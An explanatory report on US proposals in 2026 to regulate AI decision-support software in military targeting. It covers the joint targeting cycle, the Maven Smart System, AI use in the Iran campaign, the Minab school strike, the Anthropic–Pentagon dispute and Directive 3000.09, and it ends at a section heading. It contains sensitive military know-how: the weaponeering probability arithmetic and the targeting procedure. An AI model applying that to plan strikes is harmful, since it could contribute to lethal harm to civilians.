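# US defence legislation on AI in mission planning and target selection: extending the limits on autonomous weapons

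## How does the US military choose a target, and where does software come in?

Since 2012 the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) has had a policy limiting autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets on their own once a person has switched them on. In 2026 committees in both houses of Congress proposed to extend those limits to the software that helps people decide what to attack. The House Armed Services Committee's version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, covers AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. It names four uses: operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendation. These are technical terms from a process that the US military had written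 down well before it used much AI in it.

### The targeting cycle

The US military chooses targets through the joint targeting cycle, where "joint" means that more than one of the armed services takes part. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes its six phases, which overlap in practice. The joint force commander runs the whole operation, and component commanders under that officer lead the air, land, sea and special operations forces. In this process, a target is any person, place or thing that does a job for the enemy and that the military is considering acting against.

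Take an invented case: an enemy early-warning radar on a hill, two kilometres from a town.

In the first phase, the joint force commander works from the instructions of the President and the Secretary of Defense. The commander sets the operation's goals, which kinds of target come first, what forces may do to them and who else may approve targets. Here the guidance might be to blind the enemy's air defences in the north before the transport aircraft fly. Software can summarise intelligence or compare draft plans, but it has its smallest role in this phase because the product is a statement of what the commander wants.

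Phase 2, target development and prioritisation, turns the radar into a target. Analysts start with the whole air defence system and work down through its missile sites, airfields and radars to this one radar, and then to its key parts, such as the antenna and the generator. They assess how much the system depends on the radar, how fast the enemy could repair it and how easily it could move. They record their findings in an electronic target folder, along with the exact points a weapon should hit.

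Once its folder meets a set standard, the radar joins a list of candidate targets. If the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misread the site, or that civilians use it too, the intelligence agencies can vet it. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies doubt the target. A board or similar body then validates the target by checking that it serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire). Components nominate validated targets for a given period, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves a ranked list. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places.

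In this phase, software can spot objects in imagery, match them to intercepted signals, fill in the target folder, propose a nomination and rank the list. A defence official quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) described how people might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, taking into account where aircraft currently are. Mistakes here are serious because everyone later in the cycle works from the same folder. The department's manual on target development, which Aftergood (2016) brought to public notice in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, warns that carelessness at this stage can in extreme cases do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

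In phase 3, capabilities analysis, component staffs work out how to attack the target and what other effects the attack would have. Much of this work is weaponeering, which means calculating the type and number of weapons, and the method of delivery, needed to achieve the desired effect. The weaponeer gives a computer model the target's size, shape and hardness; the altitude, range and angle of the attack; and the probability of damage the commander wants. The model returns the expected result or the number of weapons needed.

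As a simplified example, suppose each bomb succeeds or fails independently and has a 70% chance of knocking out the radar if it arrives. If two bombs arrive, the chance that at least one knocks it out is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. Planners usually account for enemy defences, breakdowns and weather in a later calculation. If each bomb has a 90% chance of arriving, its overall chance of success falls to 63%. Two bombs then give about an 86% chance, so a commander who asked for 90% needs a third.

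The same staffs estimate collateral damage, or incidental harm to civilians and their property. Computer models have calculated these estimates for years, but in 2018 the Joint Chiefs limited their role by saying that, where civilians might be hurt, nobody may make the decision to strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

Phase 4 is the commander's decision. Component planners match the available aircraft, missiles and sensors to the targets and put the plan to the joint force commander, who approves, rejects or changes the target list. Staff have by then condensed the target folders into short briefs, so the commander may see the radar as one line among many. If the expected collateral damage exceeds a threshold set for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Orders then go out to the units. Software can handle the difficult task of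 scheduling which aircraft fly, with which weapons and refuelling tanker, and in what sequence.

The unit that receives the order plans its own mission in phase 5, including the route, the timing and the approach, and software can draft all of this too. (In doctrine, "mission planning" means only this unit-level work. In the debate over the bill, people use it for drafting strike plans of any size.) The crew and their controllers have to confirm that the object in front of them is the radar and that hitting it still makes sense. The engagement, which is the use of a weapon against the radar, follows.

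Finally, in phase 6, analysts judge whether the radar has stopped working, whether the weapons performed as predicted and what else the strike damaged. Image-comparison software can help. If the analysts recommend another strike, the radar goes through the targeting cycle again.

### Targets that appear without warning

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which deals with targets planners know about in advance. Some of these targets have a scheduled time of attack, while others are "on call", with a plan ready but no fixed time. Dynamic targeting deals with other targets that turn up, usually within the current 24 hours.

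Suppose the enemy also has a radar mounted on a truck, and it starts transmitting from a wood that nobody was watching. Staff now go through six quicker steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They detect the signal, establish what and where the truck is, and keep watching it. In the "target" step, they validate the target, weaponeer it, estimate the collateral damage, check for restrictions and choose an option for attack before the order goes out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour as in deliberate targeting but accept that staff may know less about the target when they strike. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, the steps can happen almost simultaneously, with much shorter coordination and approval.

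Speed matters most here. AI is already helping with the "find and fix" steps, according to GZERO Media (2026), and Tucker (2026) describes an agentic AI tool that aims to give US commanders new target options "within seconds". Checking is also hardest here. If the truck may drive off in ten minutes, a commander with a recommendation on the screen has a strong reason to act on it and little time to find out where it came from.

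### Decision support systems and weapon systems

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions but does not itself release a weapon. All the software in the hilltop radar example was decision support, whether it flagged the site, ranked it, chose the bombs or drafted the orders. By contrast, a drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on whichever transmitter it finds is an autonomous weapon system. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* defines such a system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, is about autonomous weapon systems.

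The distinction fits the classical view of war, in which destructive power comes from the hardware and people decide when and how to apply it, as *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) describes. On that view, a planning tool is more like a map than a missile. Senior officers still talk this way. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI cuts work that took hours or days to seconds.

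Both halves of Cooper's statement can be true, but using software for earlier decisions can still remove a check on mistakes. The cycle contains dozens of smaller decisions before the final one, and people used to make nearly all of them. In an Army demonstration that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite, a team of 20 using AI-enabled software did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Most of that is a gain, but those 2,000 people also caught each other's mistakes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning brings together many specialists who check each other's work, whereas an AI system may weigh the same factors in a way that is almost impossible to reconstruct. Clark said planners now also want software to choose the means of attack and assemble whole sets of strike plans. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays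 Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to officials, software had helped both to identify top-priority targets and to choose weapons in the 2026 air campaign against Iran.

According to a CNN report carried by ABC17 News, US law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in the "kill chain" (the sequence from finding a target to striking it).

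### What the law of war requires

The general law of war applies whatever tools a commander uses, and three of its duties bear directly on the choice of a target.

Distinction means attacking only military objectives. These are objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. A military radar qualifies by its nature, but a mobile phone mast qualifies only if the enemy is using it, or means to use it, for military purposes and knocking it out would bring a definite advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps that planners and commanders must take to reduce that harm, such as checking the target again, choosing a smaller bomb,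 striking at night when the road is empty, or calling the attack off if the facts change.

Software can inform each of these judgments by labelling the object, estimating casualties or listing alternatives. It is least suited to judging proportionality. A casualty estimate covers only one side of the comparison, and no common unit exists for measuring it against the value of blinding an air defence network for two days, so a person has to make that judgment and answer for it.

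### Who can change the rules

In April 2026 the Department of Defense approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which it has not published. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a June Bloomberg report based on internal documents. Under the existing procedures, a human operator initiates each action. The new version envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from operations and advances in AI. A defence official said that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets.

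That assurance is about weapons, whereas the reported change concerns who starts the earlier work. In the radar case, it might mean that software opens the target folder and requests another satellite pass before any analyst takes an interest in the hill. Which steps the new doctrine covers is not public, and it is unclear how soon the military expects them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), a manual on how to write doctrine, introduced a "futures chapter". The passage on AI may belong in one, in which case it would describe what the military expects to do later, not what it does now.

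Doctrine is the least binding kind of rule here, since a commander may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. A directive binds the whole department, but the executive branch can rewrite it without asking Congress. A recent White House memorandum, for example, gave the department 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or lets it expire. Defence statutes are usually passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The House and Senate armed services committees each write a version, and each chamber normally amends and passes its own bill. Negotiators then agree a compromise text, which may weaken or drop provisions from either side. If both chambers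 pass that text, the President signs or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The House committee's proposal would use a statute to order the department to revise its own directive, so Congress would require rules for planning software but the department would still write most of them.

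## How has the US military used AI to plan strikes, and why did Congress act in 2026?

Most of what the public knows about AI in US strike planning concerns one product, the Maven Smart System. Palantir, a software company, builds it, and the Department of Defense uses it to find possible targets and pass them to the people who approve strikes. In 2026 the department relied on it in a war with Iran, a mistaken strike killed more than a hundred children, and the maker of one of the system's AI models had a dispute with the department over weapons. Until then, Congress had mostly debated autonomous weapons.

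### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow effort to help intelligence analysts, who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Engineers thought image-recognition models could review the footage first and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, gave this history to a House subcommittee in May 2026 in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). The models worked, he wrote, but analysts still had to move findings between PowerPoint slides and eight unconnected screens. The team put engineers alongside military units and built software to fit how staff made decisions.

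Maven draws on classified satellite data and other surveillance, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. Stanley said his teams had connected new sources of intercepted signals during the Iran war and had met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. The system produces a list of possible targets in order of priority. In a March 2026 video described by ABC17 News, Stanley showed the software picking out possible targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff had previously needed eight or nine systems to do this. Maven therefore covers the targeting cycle from target development up to the commander's decision.

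Stanley says more than 50,000 people use Maven, from units near the front to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President. Stanley wants to extend this kind of software to over three million people. The department is also making Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place of its own in the defence budget.

The US military used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, according to a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Just Security also reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snowfall. Those tests are a poor guide to how well the software worked in 2026.

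### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military named its part Operation Epic Fury. Klare reports that the White House said on 8 April that more than 13,000 targets had been struck in the first 38 days. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base.

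Stanley stated that Maven and a companion system, the War Data Platform, "enabled" US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. That is roughly the number of targets in the whole campaign, so "enabled" probably means that they all passed through the software at some stage, which does not show that AI found or chose them.

The official claims about speed are also hard to interpret. Stanley wrote in one place that the tools had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and in another that synchronising targeting across the region now took hours instead of weeks. Presumably the first figure describes a single step and the second describes getting many units to agree on a plan, but he explained neither.

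Stanley gave a more precise number in a sworn declaration in June for a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He stated that the military had used AI in sending more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets over 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic. According to Just Security, Stanley also stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to this work inside Maven.

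That pace is about one target every three minutes for four days and nights. Checking each target could have taken longer than three minutes, because many staff work in parallel and the military prepares deliberate targets in advance. Just Security cites reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could process before Maven, and asks how much scrutiny each one can have had. The answer depends on how many people checked the targets and how much of the checking they finished before the war.

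### What Claude did in Venezuela and Iran

Officials have confirmed less on the record about particular AI models. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, acknowledged "a variety of advanced AI tools" in general terms. Most of what is known about the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, comes from unnamed sources.

In February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Just Security and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cite that report. It is unclear what Claude did in the raid. "Used" could mean that it summarised documents for the planners or that it proposed a route into the compound, so the report is weak evidence about targeting.

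The claims about Iran are more specific, and they conflict. Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, from The Decoder, cites reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But in Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that Claude did not draw up lists of targets, though the military was using it extensively in Iran. According to New York Times sources cited by Futurism, Claude worked with Maven to "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers".

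This disagreement may be partly about words. A model that flags 1,000 points of interest has not produced a target list as military doctrine defines one, because analysts would still have to develop, validate and nominate each target. But the difference is small if analysts accept nearly everything the model flags. A source close to Anthropic also has a reason to play down Claude's role.

### The school in Minab

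On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article summarising a Bloomberg investigation. Other counts are as high as 175.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media.

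Many people immediately suspected AI, partly because the dispute between Anthropic and the department was in the news. A preliminary military inquiry found that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a Times report relayed by Futurism. Investigators were still examining whether AI had contributed, but officials told the Times that it was "human error" either way. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed people rather than software.

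In September, reports based on an unreleased internal review said that software had played a part in the school strike after all, though a less obvious one. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US coverage, reports that commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. It says a US analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. It also reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

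According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg's sources named overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts, so Erfan's headline overstates the finding. The review's full reasoning remains secret. In July the inquiry had been with a military command for months, and leaders had held off ordering the standard intelligence review, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings that same week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 20 September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

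If the September account is right, the error came from an out-of-date record in the system, not from AI mistaking a school for a barracks. Some staff also relied on a check that the supplier says was never its responsibility. Officers had drawn up the missiles' target coordinates, so a rule about autonomous weapons would have made no difference.

The Minab strike does not prove that AI makes such mistakes more common. Lawfare lists earlier ones, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), the Inspector General found that the department had also started shutting down a legally required programme to reduce civilian harm.

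Poor records make the role of AI harder to judge. When asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians, the department said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these terms and the dates below from the later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into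 its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department soon signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted the "any lawful use" term, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but Central Command reportedly used it against Iran hours later because, as Olson explains, removing it from the department's systems would take months. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended in early September.

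The department has said that it does not intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* (2026). The dispute was therefore mainly about who sets the limits. Anthropic wanted them in the contract, while the department wanted the law to be the only limit. On 5 June, Trump issued a memorandum that went further in the department's favour. Under it, no company may be able, without the government's approval, to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces use. Commanders have good reason to want that assurance during a campaign, but it also means that a supplier who objects to how the military uses its product can't simply withdraw it.

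Anthropic's prohibition on weapons had about the same scope as the department's own policy. As worded, it did not cover software that assesses intelligence or proposes targets for people to approve, which is what Claude reportedly did in Iran. The planning work could have continued unchanged even if the department had accepted all of Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review.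 The ruling lets the department exclude a supplier but doesn't settle what limits the military should accept on its use of AI.

### The military's case for the tools

Supporters of the tools point to the amount of information that analysts never get to. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff were "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts and too little processing power. He favours using AI in target selection. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. He is mainly concerned with whether commanders keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

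The other main argument is competition with rival powers. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace human decisions with AI, for instance in weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told a Senate committee "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and named "targeting cycles" among the uses of AI. The need for speed is easiest to defend when missiles are already on their way, and is a weaker reason to rush checks on fixed targets at the start of a campaign, when the attacker chooses the date.

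The Minab case is an argument for better software. In a connected system, the analyst's 2019 note might have reached the officers who drew up the coordinates. Stanley describes the War Data Platform as a "single source of truth" for military and intelligence data, which seems to be the kind of repair needed. But even with linked databases, someone has to be responsible for comparing an old target record with newer evidence, and for testing whether the software does this reliably.

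### From weapons to planning software

After the Minab strike, members of Congress asked first about planning, the work done before anyone fires a weapon. Early in March, 46 Senate Democrats wrote to the department about the strike. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. They also asked what part AI played in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence, and making legal determinations", quoted in Common Dreams' *Did US Military Rely on AI Targeting for Bombing of Iranian School?* (2026).

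Those letters came from the minority party, but a committee with a Republican majority produced the proposal to regulate planning software. Stanley gave his May statement to the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation, which later set out the provision, so its members had read the department's claim that AI-enabled software was behind 13,000 strikes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the department had used AI decision support heavily for strike planning in Iran, and that the provision meant "you now need to have some kind of governance around those too".

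Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, told the magazine that such planning systems need legislative oversight "at a minimum". He also worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the tools improved.

Lawmakers had reason to doubt that the department's own rules would stay the same. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), warned that officials can also reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise directives. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that Congress will find it much harder to add requirements once the military depends on a system and contractors depend on the programme.

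Many of the proposals still focused on the final decision to strike. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the spread of modern AI into more kinds of operation more urgent than autonomy itself. Yet one of its two main recommendations is to give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, a delay that would not have saved the school in Minab. In May and June several senators introduced military AI bills. Nearly all of them require some form of human control, but Just Security found little in them about where in the process human judgment matters most. On 17 July Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bipartisan bill that would require people to make the final decision to use lethal force, as Axios reported in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

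Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that human approval may not secure human control over AI-enabled decisions, and that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This appears to be the hearing listed as *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that examines human rights questions but does not write laws. The listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the department or from a company that supplies the software. The hearing took place too late to have prompted the bills of May, June and July, but the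 witnesses' warning fits what investigators reportedly found at Minab, where officers drew up the coordinates themselves from a record that was years out of date.

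## What does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require, and what does it leave out?

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 as Deputy Secretary of Defense. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and binds every part of the department, including the combatant commands. In the department's own news report, an official speaking on background described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change". Advocates and experts similarly told Breaking Defense that the revision put no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, although the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 by adding ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group.

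The directive sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons, and requires some of them to pass an extra review by senior officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that US policy does not ban these weapons, although some news reports have described it as a ban.

### Who selects the target?

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. It defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The words "for engagement" distinguish choosing a target to attack from spotting a possible one.

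An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once activated. One type, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, can engage targets without a person's approval, but a person can monitor it and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

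Suppose again that an enemy radar truck is transmitting from a wood. If an operator picks out that truck and fires a missile that homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it. If the operator instead sends a drone to patrol the area for two hours and attack any radar of that model, the drone is autonomous, because the operator chose only a type of target and left the drone to select the truck. If the operator also has a video feed and a button to call off the attack, the drone is operator-supervised but still autonomous.

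The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive first came out, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version has only "operator". The change probably means little, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

The phrase "specific target group" is harder to interpret. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks but exclude a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a case between the two. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If it may, the operator's original choice would extend to vehicles that nobody has looked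 at since they moved.

A weapon's category depends on how the department intends to use it as well as on what it can do. The defence company Anduril makes Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. But in 2023 its chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target, and Just Security concludes that the military reportedly runs a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Because a change of orders could reverse that, the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous for the purpose of deciding whether it needs senior review. It also forbids commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one, or modify it to become one, without specific approval.

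The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank selected targets and time the shot, provided "that operator control is retained over the decision to select" the targets.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate rule requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

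The directive does not define "appropriate". In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it "a flexible term" because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations had described the vagueness as deliberate, according to Just Security.

Human judgment over the use of force is also broader than control of the weapon, because it means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to launch the weapon, but after that it can act by itself. For the radar-hunting drone, a commander might check whether a nearby civilian airport has a similar radar, whether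 friendly troops are in the area and how long the drone will stay up. The commander then orders the launch, and nobody has to approve the drone's choice of truck or its dive.

A flexible rule makes sense because people can't always approve each shot. A ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles may not have time, and a drone can't receive approval if the enemy has jammed its radio link. But the rule relies on a commander's judgment at launch, which depends on how well the commander can foresee what the weapon will encounter. A fire engine with an unfamiliar transmitter might drive past, or the enemy might set up decoys.

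Much of the rest of the directive is meant to make that foresight possible. The weapon must work as expected in realistic tests against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or seek the operator's input. The relevant staff must be able to understand and audit its technology and data sources, and its controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. The directive's definition of failure makes clear that the aim is to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so perfect safety is not required.

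Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The term "in the loop" normally refers to weapons whose targets a person selects. The directive has no general rule requiring this, and the Congressional Research Service states explicitly that the human-judgment requirement does not mean having a human in the loop. The official may have been describing the department's practice, which could be more cautious than its policy, but commanders can change a practice without amending the directive.

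### The senior review

The directive requires testing and a legal review for all the weapons it covers. For some autonomous weapons, it also requires approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development of major programmes starts at a decision point called Milestone B. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review, once the early work on reducing technical risk is over. Fielding means making a weapon available for real operations, and includes the operational use of prototypes.

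The flow chart that the department added in 2023 starts by asking whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon, or whether the department intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. If either is true, the weapon needs no senior review. The chart then goes through the exemptions for autonomous weapons, all of which are limited to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people:

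- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a jammer that disables a drone's electronics.

An automatic gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship is therefore exempt if a sailor can stop it. A gun that automatically fires at people approaching a base needs the review even if someone supervises it. The drone that hunts radars also needs the review, because it is used for attack rather than defence.

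The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official depends on whether the approval is for development or fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
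| Risk of failure | The design minimises failures and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

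The officials also check the weapon against the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Before development, they check that the weapon will keep to the intended time and area. Before fielding, they check that operators have adequate training and controls they can understand. A working group from across the department supports them and can advise a military service that isn't sure whether its weapon needs the review.

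An approved weapon must go back for review if a new version's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. This is a demanding rule for software that engineers update often, although how demanding depends largely on what "substantially" means.

If there is an "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes only the requirement for senior approval and the checks that go with it, so the general rules on human judgment, testing and the law of war still apply.

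It is hard to know how well these requirements work. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment when a reporter asked about particular weapons in September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" almost three years later.

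The silence may mean that the military had few weapons that needed the review, that programme managers kept a person in charge of selecting targets in order to avoid it, or that reviews took place in secret. Human Rights Watch also asked who decides whether a weapon needs a review. The directive partly addresses this by stating that the department's acquisition rules must require staff to document any finding that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. It does not require anyone to publish that document.

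### Software that is not a weapon

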